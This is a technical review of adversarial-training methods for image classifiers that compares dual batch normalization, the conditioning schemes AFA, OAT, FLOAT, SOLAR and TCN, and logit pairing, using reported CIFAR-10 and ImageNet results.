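Wang and colleagues (2020) found that a network's batch normalization (BN) statistics change abruptly, rather than gradually, as attacked images gain weight in training. They trained several copies of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, each with a different weight λ on the loss from attacked images, and plotted the stored mean and variance of all 512 channels in the last BN layer. The statistics of the network with λ = 0, which had trained only on clean images, were far from those of every other network, even the one with λ = 0.1. The networks with non-zero weights largely overlapped. Because of this gap, their method, Once-for-all Adversarial Training (OAT), which lets the user set the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training, uses one set of BN layers for λ = 0 and another for every other value.

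These results are compatible because they measure different things. AFA's plot shows how one network's features change as the images change, while OAT's plot compares networks trained with different values of λ, which controls how much attacked images count in training, not how large the attacks are. The jump between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 shows that even a little adversarial training produces a network with different statistics, but it doesn't show how far an attack moves the features of one network. The channels also can't be compared one by one, because separately trained networks may use the same channel for different features.

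Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, present a similar plot as evidence that clean and attacked images form two domains. They trained one ResNet-26 on clean ImageNet images and another on attacked ones, and found clearly different statistics in the fifteenth layer. Because the two networks have different weights, this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the weights.

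### Statistics or learned parameters

Dual BN gives each kind of image its own statistics, μ and σ, and its own learned scale and shift, γ and β. Under the two-domain explanation, the benefit comes from the separate statistics. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of shared and separate statistics and shared and separate scale and shift. The table gives their results in percent. The third column shows whether the test used the "attacked" or "clean" set of BN values, and AA is AutoAttack.

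| Statistics | Scale and shift | BN set used | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 | AA, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-10, 16/255 | AA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Single | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | Attacked | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 31.67 | 23.14 |
| Separate | Separate | Clean | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 94.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
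| Shared | Separate | Attacked | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 30.89 | 23.43 |
| Shared | Separate | Clean | 94.74 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 94.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Separate | Shared | Attacked | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 21.92 | 10.64 |
| Separate | Shared | Clean | 89.22 | 49.48 | 42.95 | 86.35 | 1.08 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit of dual BN does not show up under PGD-10. At 8/255, the single-BN network trails the dual-BN network by less than two points under PGD-10 but by 39 points under AutoAttack. The clean branch of dual BN has almost no robustness (0.10%), which matters if an attacker can influence which branch the network uses.

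Separate scales and shifts alone reproduce nearly the whole gain. With shared statistics, the network scores 44.63% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 46.19% for full dual BN, and at 16/255 the two are level. Zhang and colleagues argue that this refutes the older explanation, but their results at 8/255 are more mixed, because separate statistics alone also raise accuracy from 7.03% to 42.96%. With the clean statistics, that network combines 89.22% clean accuracy with 42.95% under AutoAttack, a balance that neither branch of dual BN offers. Separate statistics fall well short only at 16/255, where they reach 10.64%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training being harder at that budget.

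They also trained a network with the statistics swapped, so that the branch for attacked images used the statistics of clean images and vice versa. At 16/255 it scored 22.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.51% for ordinary dual BN (though their main table gives 23.14%). Since swapping the statistics made so little difference, mixing them is very unlikely to be why the single-BN network does so badly.

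In a network trained with dual BN at 8/255, replacing the attacked branch's stored statistics with the clean branch's after training cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.19% to 9.16%. But when Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics by running clean images through the attacked branch, with its own scales and shifts, accuracy was 46.55%. With the clean branch's scales and shifts, accuracy was zero whichever images they used to compute the statistics.

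The statistics stored in one layer depend on the scales and shifts of the layers before it. Suppose a standardised feature has the value 0.5. A branch with scale γ = 1 and shift β = 0 passes on 0.5, and a branch with γ = 2 and β = 1 passes on 2. The next layer will then store different means for the two branches, even if both receive the same images.

Zhang and colleagues object that the clean and attacked images in Xie and Yuille's plot had passed through different scales and shifts, so either the images or the scales and shifts could have caused the gap between their statistics. When they repeated the measurement with the same scales and shifts for both kinds of image, the gap nearly vanished. Changing the scales and shifts while keeping the images the same produced a large gap. They found the same pattern in every layer using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution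 must move to match another.

They then compared the effects of attacks and random noise of the same size on an ordinary ResNet-18 that had never trained on attacked images. At a size of 16/255, random noise lowered its accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack lowered it to zero. Yet both moved the feature statistics (each channel's mean and variance) by about the same distance, so these statistics give little indication of whether a change to the image is harmful.

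### Two tasks

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a "two-task hypothesis". When a network trains on both clean and attacked images, the same weights have to classify clean images accurately and resist attacks, and the two tasks push the weights toward different values. On this view, Dual BN helps because it gives each task some parameters of its own, and those parameters don't have to be in a normalization layer.

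To test this, they gave a network with a single set of BN layers two final layers, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. At 16/255, the final layer for attacked images scored 16.50% under AutoAttack, less than dual BN's 22.51% but far above the fully shared network's 0.48%. They also tried to reduce the conflict without adding parameters, by adding a KL term like the one in TRADES to the single-BN network's loss. This network reached 23.60% under AutoAttack and 68.86% on clean images, beating the attacked branch of dual BN on both. Separate normalization is therefore unnecessary for robustness, even when training includes clean images.

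Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, had already reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet, with attacks at 4/255. They trained ResNet-50 on clean and attacked images with three kinds of normalization. Without a second set of parameters, robust accuracy fell almost to zero with all three. This contradicts the two-domain explanation, under which layer normalization and group normalization should have worked, because they compute their statistics for each image separately. Once each kind of image had its own scales and shifts, even with shared BN statistics, all three matched dual BN, which scored above 34%.

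Rebuffi and colleagues' result for group normalization contradicts the 39.0% that Xie and Yuille reported. Rebuffi's group attributes the discrepancy to the attacks, because Xie and Yuille's had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, while their own could cause any error. This difference may also explain why Xie and Yuille saw no problem with ordinary BN at 8/255.

A network needs very few separate parameters for clean and attacked images. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a Vision Transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its input includes one extra learned token, and they trained two versions of that token, one for clean images and one for attacked images. This added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. The network's final layer doesn't read the extra token, so the token can only affect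 the answer by changing how the network processes the patches.

| Training | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Clean accuracy, robust mode | PGD-40 at 4/255, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64 | – | – |
| Attacked images only | – | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both, separate scales and shifts | 83.63 | 77.65 | 50.02 |
| Both, separate extra token | 83.56 | 77.69 | 49.87 |

A network trained on clean and attacked images without separate parameters for each reached 82.37% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Adding the separate token restored most of the robustness, but the network still scored more than six points below one trained only on attacked images. Giving attacked images slightly more weight in the loss narrowed the gap. On a harder test that included AutoAttack, the network with the reweighted loss scored 49.55%, while the one trained only on attacked images scored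 54.15%.

Evidence from medical images also fits the two-task view. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 with dual BN on nearly 200,000 chest X-rays and found that the two branches learned different scales. They then measured how similar each layer's features were to every other layer's. The clean branch resembled an ordinary network, with weak similarity between distant layers. The attacked branch resembled an adversarially trained network with a single BN, in which about the first 35 layers carried nearly the same information. Han and colleagues themselves attributed the need for dual BN to the different statistics of clean and attacked images.

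The older explanation, which blames the BN statistics, is still in use. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* starts from it and reports that a ResNet-50 scored 23.56% without BN and 13.57% with it under PGD at 8/255 on ImageNet. Rebuffi and colleagues note, however, that removing BN weakens the network against stronger attacks, so this result may be weaker support for the explanation than it appears. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) justifies separate BN layers by the "mixture distribution problem", although it classifies every test image with the set for attacked images and uses the other set only during training.

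### Blending two branches

The dispute matters for AFA because its formula for batch normalization includes only the statistics, (x − μ)/σ, and leaves out scale and shift. Standard BN layers have both, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the scales and shifts determined whether a trained network was robust. At test time a BN layer multiplies each feature by one fixed number and adds another:

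BN(x) = a·x + b, with a = γ/σ and b = β − γμ/σ.

Blending two such layers with weights W and 1 − W gives

(W·a₀ + (1 − W)·a₁)·x + W·b₀ + (1 − W)·b₁,

which is another layer of the same form. If AFA uses standard BN layers, it is therefore blending learned parameters as well as statistics, and a drift in the statistics alone cannot tell us whether the result will be robust.

The drift gives some reason to expect that two reference strengths can cover the range between them. If a channel's mean moves from 2 on clean images to 3 at 8/255 without reversing direction, some mixture of the two values will match its mean at 4/255. But the same mixing weight works for every channel only if all their means have completed the same fraction of their change at that strength. If one has completed half its change by 4/255 and another 90%, no single weight will match both. For small FGSM attacks, the approximation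 given earlier implies that the means meet this condition, since each changes in proportion to ε. The variances may not, because of the ε² term.

Rebuffi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that blending can work. When they mixed the clean and robust versions of the extra token in different proportions, clean accuracy and robustness traded off smoothly. When they instead mixed all the weights of two separately trained networks, both accuracies dropped immediately. Intermediate settings seem to be usable because the clean and robust versions share nearly all their weights. However, all the attacks had the same budget of 4/255, so the experiment doesn't show whether each blend suits a particular attack strength.

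A network that sets its own blend also has to estimate the attack from a single image, whereas AFA's plot shows averages over many. Pictures of a truck and a cat can differ far more in a given channel than clean and attacked images differ on average. Random noise can also shift the averages about as far as an attack does, at least in an ordinary network. The FGSM images in the plot were designed only to raise the loss, but an attacker who knows that the network responds to the drift can search for a harmful change that causes little drift.

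## How can one network adjust its features to the attack?

To adjust its features to an attack, a network needs some information about the attack. AFA tries to get this information from the image itself. Other designs use conditioning, in which the user gives the network a number that changes how it processes every image. In OAT, the number sets how much weight robustness gets relative to clean accuracy. In the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which Hou and Liu proposed after comparing training budgets, the number is the expected attack strength.

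### AFA: five branches, then two

AFA trains in two stages. In stage I, the network has five parallel sets of BN values, or branches, for attack strengths of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The branches share all other weights. Each training step follows AdvProp's procedure, extended to more branches. The trainer attacks the same batch of clean images at each of the four non-zero strengths, with the matching branch switched on each time, and passes the clean images through the strength-0 branch. It then sums the five losses and updates the weights once.

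The loss on attacked images can take several forms. Zhao and colleagues combined AFA with plain PGD training, TRADES and two other methods. Stage I lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

In stage II, the trainer deletes the three middle branches and keeps BN0, for clean images, and BN4, for images attacked at 8/255. All the existing weights stay fixed. For another 20 epochs, the trainer adjusts only a small added network, the weight generator, which reads the features x entering a BN layer and produces a number W0 between 0 and 1. The output of the layer is then

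x̂ = W0 · BN0(x) + (1 − W0) · BN4(x).

The generator has two convolution layers, each followed by batch normalization and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. It then averages each channel over the whole image, which keeps a feature's overall level but discards its location. Finally, it passes the averages through two fully connected layers and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

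### A worked blend

Suppose a feature has the value 3. BN0 has stored a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and BN4 has stored a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, as AFA's published formula does, BN0 gives (3 − 1)/1 = 2 and BN4 gives (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. If W0 is 0.7, the blend is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55.

Averaging the statistics first gives a different answer. The mean and standard deviation would both be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, so the feature would be (3 − 1.3)/1.3, or about 1.31.

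To produce 1.55, a single BN layer equivalent to the blend would need a mean and standard deviation of about 1.18, closer to BN0's values than the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 suggest. This happens because the equivalent standard deviation is

σ = 1 / (W0/σ₀ + (1 − W0)/σ₄),

which gives extra influence to the branch with the smaller deviation. The case for AFA was that the statistics of a medium attack lie between those of a weak and a strong one, but its formula doesn't average the statistics in proportion to the weights. The generator can make up for this by choosing a different W0, though only for all channels at once.

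### What the weight generator learns

The preprint by Zhao and colleagues explains that stage II uses images attacked at various strengths without telling the model which strength each one has. The only training signal is the classification loss L. Let g be the rate at which L changes with a blended feature. Then

∂L/∂W0 = Σ g · (BN0(x) − BN4(x)),

where the sum runs over all the features in the layer. In the worked example, the difference between the two branches is 1.5. If a lower value of that feature would reduce the loss, g is positive, and the feature pushes training to lower W0, which moves the blend towards BN4's output of 0.5.

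The generator therefore learns which blend leads to the right label, which may not be the one that matches the attack. If a clean picture of a cat is easier to classify with BN4 than with BN0, training will shift the blend for that picture towards BN4.

On average, BN4's share of the blend still rose with the attack strength ε when Zhao and colleagues used a ResNet-34 to create CIFAR-10 images attacked at random strengths. They describe the relationship as nonlinear. They didn't compare the learned weights with a fixed blend, such as W0 = 0.5 for every image, so it's unclear how much of AFA's accuracy comes from adapting to the attack.

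In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues place the blend at the second-last convolution layer but don't say how a branch is selected in the earlier BN layers at test time. If those layers have only one set of values, clean and attacked images must share it. Sharing every BN layer left Zhang and colleagues' network with little robustness under AutoAttack.

They also don't say whether the attacks in stage II target the blended network. If the attacks target only one branch, the generator never trains on images designed to mislead it. The generator is differentiable, so an attacker can use its gradients to change the weight as well as the final answer.

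### Why train branches only to delete them?

Zhao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different numbers of branches in stage I, but the final network always had two branches. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD at each test budget.

| Branches in stage I | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 48.1 | 76.2 |
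| 3 | 95.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 | 72.3 | 48.6 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 77.9 |
| 9 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 72.9 | 50.4 | 78.1 |

Increasing the number of branches from two to five raises the average by 1.7 points, and increasing it from five to nine adds only 0.2. The deleted branches can affect the final network only through the weights they shared with the others, so their benefit must come from training those weights in stage I.

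More branches also mean more training on attacked images. Each step includes one attacked batch with two branches and eight with nine. Zhao and colleagues did not train a two-branch network on as many attacked batches as the nine-branch one, so the gain could come from the variety of strengths or from the extra training. They also don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, and a difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

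The extra attacks make stage I slow. With 20-step PGD, which Zhao and colleagues used for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, each attack takes 20 gradient computations and training on the result takes one more. A training step with five branches therefore needs 4 × 21 + 1 = 85 gradient computations, about four times the 21 needed for adversarial training at one strength. With nine branches, it needs 169. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the added computation, especially for slow attacks, but give no timings.

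### OAT: the user sets the balance

OAT trains one network to behave like a family of networks, each trained with a different weight λ on the loss from attacked images. For every image in a batch, the trainer draws λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The network receives λ as an input, and its loss is λ times the loss on the attacked image plus 1 − λ times the loss on the clean one.

If λ is 0.1, the loss on the clean image has nine times the weight of the loss on the attacked one, so the network learns to favour clean accuracy when given that value. If λ is 1, only the loss on the attacked image counts. After training, the user can adjust the network's behaviour by changing λ.

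OAT always trains against seven-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. It never trains on attacks limited to 2/255 or 4/255, and no value of λ corresponds to them, although Zhao and colleagues describe OAT as a network that takes the attack strength as an input. A user who expects these weaker attacks would have to test several settings of λ.

Wang and colleagues give the network a different list of 128 numbers for each training value of λ. The lists come from a random orthogonal matrix, so they are all at right angles to one another. On CIFAR-10, OAT's best clean accuracy was 93.68% with lists of 128 numbers, 93.16% with lists of 16, and 92.53% with the plain value of λ.

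In such a code, the list for 0.1 is as far from the list for 0.2 as it is from the list for 1, so the network has to learn the order of the settings itself. Wang and colleagues nevertheless tested values that OAT had not trained on, such as 0.15 and 0.7. On SVHN, OAT did about as well as, or better than, networks trained separately for those values. However, they describe codes only for the training values and don't explain what code a new value receives.

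### FiLM: changing channels with a number

The code for λ affects the network through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a technique from visual reasoning, where it lets a question about a picture change how a network processes the picture. After every BN layer, OAT transforms each channel h of features according to

FiLM(h) = γ(λ) · h + β(λ).

Two small networks compute the scale γ and the shift β for each channel from the code for λ. If a channel has feature values of 2 and 4, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 1 turn them into 2 and 3. Another value of λ could amplify the same channel or reduce it to almost zero. The convolution filters stay the same, but later layers receive a different mixture of what the filters detect.

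A BN layer also has a scale and a shift, but they are fixed after training. FiLM makes them functions of the user's input, so each setting can have its own scale and shift.

FiLM needs little computation but can need many parameters. For a layer with 512 channels, a small network that turns 128 numbers into 512 and then into another 512 has 128 × 512 + 512 × 512 = 327,680 weights, so a pair has about 655,000. A 3 × 3 convolution between two layers of 512 channels has about 2.4 million. The FiLM networks take little time because they run only once, while the convolution applies its weights at every position in the image. For the version of OAT with adjustable width, Wang and colleagues put the extra computation for a ResNet-34 at about 1.7%.

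### The switch between two sets of BN layers

OAT uses one set of BN layers when the user sets λ to 0 and another set for all other values, whether or not the image has been attacked. When λ is 0.2, for example, the clean and attacked versions of a training image both go through the second set. In AdvProp, clean and attacked images always go through different BN layers.

With one set of BN layers, changing λ had almost no effect. On SVHN, accuracy under attack stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% as λ fell from 1 to 0.1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. With two sets, the user could move a single network from 94.43% clean accuracy and 62.16% accuracy under attack to 97.07% clean and 37.32% under attack.

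The difficulty came from training with λ = 0, which gives attacked images no weight. When Wang and colleagues left it out, a CIFAR-10 network with one set of BN layers came within half a point of separately trained networks at the remaining settings. But without the setting best suited to clean images, its best clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.1% for OAT with two sets.

### FLOAT: noise instead of FiLM

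Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off*, removed the FiLM networks to save time and memory. Their method, FLOAT, adds random noise to the convolution weights when the network processes attacked images. Each weight w becomes

w′ = w + λ · α · η.

Here η is random noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and α is a scale that each layer learns. During training, λ is either 0 or 1. Half of each batch is clean images, which pass through the original weights and one set of BN layers. The other half is attacked images, which pass through the noisy weights and a second set of BN layers. The two halves count equally in the loss.

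After training, the user can choose settings in between by replacing λ with any number from 0 to 1. If a weight is 0.10, its noise is −0.04 and α is 0.5, full noise makes the weight 0.08 and half the noise makes it 0.09. Kundu and colleagues got this idea from a small network trained with noisy weights. As they reduced the noise, the network became more accurate on clean images but less robust.

FLOAT trains up to 1.43 times as fast as OAT, whose networks have up to 1.47 times as many parameters. Kundu and colleagues attribute the faster training to leaving out intermediate values of λ, but this also means that the network is never trained for those values. The BN layers also switch abruptly, because any λ above 0 selects the set for attacked images. At λ = 0.01, the network uses almost the same weights as for clean images but the BN layers for attacked ones, a combination that never occurs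 in training.

Random weights also complicate testing. If the network draws new noise for every pass, each PGD step attacks a slightly different network, so a thorough attacker has to average gradients over many draws.

Kundu and colleagues also object that OAT depends heavily on the list of λ values used in training. In their experiments, changing the list moved clean accuracy by up to 11.03 points and accuracy under attack by up to 21.97. Wang and colleagues had found almost no difference on SVHN after adding 0.6 and 0.8 to their list. The two groups tried different lists, and Kundu's group reports the largest change for CIFAR-10. Kundu's group also mentions that some lists leave the network with no robustness at λ = 0, but OAT gives attacked images no weight at that setting, so it doesn't train the network to be robust there.

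### SOLAR: a separate output for each network size

Wang and colleagues also built a version of OAT, called OATS, that lets the user choose the size of the network. Each smaller network uses only some of the channels in each layer, such as the first half. All sizes share convolution weights, but each has its own two sets of BN layers, so three sizes need six sets.

In *SOLAR*, Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) also gave each size its own final layer. They argue that networks of different widths produce different features, and that a shared final layer is a compromise between them. Of these final layers, each training image updates only the one for the size in use. They treat λ as in OATS, and the training attacks still have a budget of 8/255.

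On CIFAR-10, SOLAR improved on OATS by up to 4.71 points on clean images and up to 7.71 points under attack. The smaller networks generally gained more. Tareen and colleagues report the best of several runs for each experiment, which makes small gains hard to judge. The additional final layers increased the number of parameters by only 0.08% in a related network, a ResNet-34 with eight sizes that was trained without attacks.

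SOLAR makes OATS better suited to devices with different amounts of memory, but it doesn't give the network more information about the attack. A separate final layer for each value of λ would come closer to doing that. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, separate final layers for clean and attacked images restored part of the robustness that a shared network had lost.

### TCN: the user states the attack strength

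TCN takes ε itself as an input. Hou and Liu start from the hypothesis that networks trained for different strengths would learn largely the same features, so that storing them separately is wasteful. They replace the separate networks with one shared network F and a small adjustment T that depends on the strength:

F(x; ε) ≈ T(F(x); ε).

The adjustment is again FiLM, in the form

(1 + Γ(ε)) · h + B(ε).

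When Γ and B are both zero, the features pass through unchanged, so the small network that computes Γ and B only has to learn how much to change the shared features. Adjusting the features this way increases a ResNet-18's parameter count from 11.17 to 11.69 million, or by 4.6%, and its computation by less than 0.1%.

TCN turns ε into a longer list of numbers with a Fourier encoding:

Φ(ε) = [ sin(2πωε), cos(2πωε) ],

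where ω is a list of random frequencies. Each frequency contributes one sine and one cosine. If ε is a fraction of the full pixel range, a frequency of 1 gives (0.10, 1.00) at 4/255 and (0.20, 0.98) at 8/255, which are hard to tell apart. A frequency of 10 gives (0.83, 0.55) and (0.92, −0.39). Low frequencies show that two budgets are close, and high frequencies make small differences between them easier to use.

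Hou and Liu compared the Fourier encoding with two simpler ones and found that it worked best overall. One of the simpler encodings gave each training budget its own learned list of numbers, which provides no natural way to move between budgets. The other used the plain value of ε, which they judged too limited to express how the features should change. The weaker result for the plain value agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings for λ.

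### Training TCN at several budgets

During training, the trainer draws a budget, gives it to the network, and attacks the image within that budget while the network uses the same setting. Hou and Liu used budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and drew clean images more often than the rest. The probability of a clean image is

p = M / (M + N),

where N is the number of non-zero budgets, here four, and M is a number the trainer chooses. The four attack budgets share the remaining probability equally. M = 1 therefore gives all five budgets the same chance, while M = 3 makes 43% of the training images clean and gives each attack budget about 14%.

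Hou and Liu tried four values of M on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean images and under PGD-20 at 8/255, with the network set to the correct budget each time.

| M | Share of clean images | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92.08 | 43.45 | 94.19 | 48.27 |
| 2 | 33% | 92.77 | 44.85 | 94.56 | 46.63 |
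| 3 | 43% | 93.85 | 45.16 | 94.35 | 45.36 |
| 4 | 50% | 93.62 | 44.23 | 94.91 | 43.71 |

In the wide network, training on more clean images reduces robustness, as expected. Raising M from 1 to 4 increases accuracy by 0.72 points on clean images and lowers it by 4.56 points at 8/255. In ResNet-18, both accuracies rise until M reaches 3. The gain at 8/255 is surprising because the network trains on fewer attacks of that strength, and without repeated runs, some of it may be chance.

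Hou and Liu's main CIFAR-10 results use M = 3 for ResNet-18 and M = 2 for the wide network. They don't mention using a separate set of images to choose M. If they chose it from the test results, those results are slightly too favourable.

The row for M = 1 helps separate the effect of conditioning from the effect of extra clean images. At M = 1, TCN was more than four points better than the ordinary ResNet-18 trained at random budgets, both on clean images and at 8/255. The two networks were similar except that TCN received the correct attack budget for each test.

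### Smaller features for larger attacks

Hou and Liu also recorded the scale Γ in 16 layers of a trained TCN, and it fell in every layer as ε rose. The multiplier 1 + Γ went from 1.025 for clean images to 0.989 at 8/255 in the second layer, and from 1.071 to 1.036 in the fourth. Hou and Liu write that the magnitude of Γ increases with the attack, but their figures show a decrease in most layers. At 8/255, the multiplier was still above 1 in 13 of the 16 layers, so most layers still amplified their features, but by less than for clean images.

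The changes are small, but they can accumulate across layers. If each layer only scaled the output of the one before it, the final features would be about 26% smaller at the 8/255 setting than at the clean setting. This is a rough estimate, because a ResNet also has connections that skip layers, and FiLM shifts the features as well as scaling them.

Hou and Liu suggest that smaller features reduce the influence of the attack. Scaling alone can't fully explain that reduction, because it shrinks the useful part of a feature by the same proportion as the disturbance. A ReLU network with no shifts would give the same answer if every feature became 26% smaller. To change the answer, TCN must treat some channels differently from others or change the balance between features and shifts. A single value per layer doesn't show which it does.

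Another measurement shows that the settings form an ordered series. Hou and Liu gave the same clean images to TCN at each setting and measured how far the class scores moved from those at the clean setting. The distance was 17.59 at the 1/255 setting, 29.33 at 2/255, 53.42 at 4/255 and 86.33 at 8/255.

They trained TCN at only five attack strengths, though they describe it as covering an infinite range. When they tested attacks of 3, 5, 6 and 7/255, they set the network to the next higher training budget, so attacks of 5, 6 and 7/255 all used the 8/255 setting. The test shows that TCN can resist strengths it did not train on, but because it reused settings from training, it doesn't show that the Fourier encoding can produce a useful new setting for 6/255.

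### What each method must know

The methods differ most in what someone has to decide before the network classifies an image.

| Method | What varies in training | What adjusts the network | What the user supplies at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | Attack strength, from 0 to 8/255 | A blend of two BN branches | Nothing |
| OAT | Weight λ on attacks of 8/255 | Two sets of BN layers and FiLM | λ |
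| FLOAT | Clean or attacked images | Two sets of BN layers and noise in the weights | The amount of noise |
| SOLAR | λ and network size | As in OAT, with BN layers and a final layer for each size | λ and the size |
| TCN | Attack strength, from 0 to 8/255 | FiLM | The expected ε |

A user of OAT, FLOAT or SOLAR has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness, but doesn't have to know the strength of an attack. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that becomes more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings. Users can base the decision on how harmful a mistake would be, even if they don't know whether an attack will come.

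TCN needs an estimate of the attack strength, which the attacker controls, and its best results assume that the estimate is exactly right. With the network set for clean images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 11.68%, compared with 45.16% at the correct setting. Hou and Liu acknowledge this requirement and leave unknown strengths to future work. A cautious user could always choose 8/255, but would then lose some of the clean accuracy that conditioning is meant to preserve.

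AFA avoids this problem by computing its own blend for each image. However, this gives the attacker some control over the blend, because changing the pixels can alter the features from which AFA computes its weight. An attacker can't change TCN's setting this way because the user supplies it.

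## Can features be trained to stay the same whatever the strength?

AFA, OAT and TCN adjust the network to the changes an attack makes in its features. The opposite approach trains the features not to change. The network then needs only one set of parameters for all images and no estimate of the attack strength, and an attacker has no blend or setting to manipulate.

The trainer adds a penalty to the classification loss. Let h(x) be the features of a clean image, x′ an attacked version of it, and D a measure of how far two lists of features differ. The general form is

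min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( h(x), h(x′) ) ],

where λ now sets the weight of the penalty. Some methods compute the classification loss on attacked images as well, or on those alone. D can be a plain distance, or it can come from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell clean features from attacked ones. TRADES already has a penalty of this kind on the class probabilities. Other methods apply it to features inside the network or to the logits, the class scores before their conversion into probabilities. Without the classification term, a network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same features.

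### From small attacks to larger ones

Suppose the correct class's score leads by 3 points, and no attack of size 8/255 can cut that lead by more than 1 point. If the scores change in proportion to attack size, an attacker needs 24/255 to change the answer. Training at one attack size would then give resistance to larger attacks too.

This inference assumes that the features are smooth, meaning that they cannot start to change much faster just outside the training budget. The penalty doesn't ensure this. Imagine a feature that responds to a change of size t in one pixel value with

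max(0, 1000 · (t − 8/255)).

A ReLU network can easily compute such a function. The feature stays at zero for every change up to 8/255, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but it reaches 3.9 at 9/255.

Even within the training budget, the penalty can be low while attacks still move the features. The trainer can measure it only on the attacks that PGD finds, and gradient masking can keep PGD from finding the ones that move the features most.

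### Logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) penalised the L2 distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give both images the same label, but not that an attacked cat picture is more like its own original than like a picture of another cat. The penalty was meant to teach this too.

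On ImageNet, under attacks of up to 16/255, their network with logit pairing scored 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for one trained on clean and attacked images without it. This seemed to be a breakthrough, but the attacks took at most ten steps, and each aimed at one particular wrong class.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. With up to 1,000 steps of PGD at 16/255, its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it assigned the attacker's chosen class to 98.6% of the images. When any error counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots around individual images showed that pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier. PGD needed more steps to find a harmful change, but such changes still existed. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published results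 came from other, unreleased models, so the re-test doesn't directly refute the 27.9%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018) also trained their own networks, with and without pairing. The table gives accuracy in percent at 16/255. The weak attack is ten steps of PGD from one starting point, and the thorough one is 400 larger steps from each of 100 starting points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

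| Dataset | Training | Clean | Weak attack | Thorough attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Half clean, half attacked | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same, with pairing | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked only | 65.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same, with pairing | 65.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Half clean, half attacked | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | The same, with pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
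| Tiny-ImageNet | Attacked only | 41.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | The same, with pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 16.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Released model with pairing | 72.0 | 31.8 | 3.6 |

Pairing adds three or four percentage points when half the training images are clean, but almost nothing when all of them are attacked. The released model looks best under the weak attack and worst under the thorough one. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so a difference of 0.2 points is two images. They also doubt that the remaining gain is real, because pairing distorts the loss surface and an even more thorough attack might remove the gain.

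Kannan and colleagues also tried two penalties that take less computation and involve no attacked images. One pulls together the logits of randomly paired clean images, usually of different classes, and the other keeps the logits small. On MNIST, the second penalty appeared to give 70.6% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3. Mosbach and colleagues reduced this to 5.0% by running the attack with larger steps and 10,000 starting points. A penalty on the logits can therefore cause gradient masking by itself.

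### Fooling a discriminator

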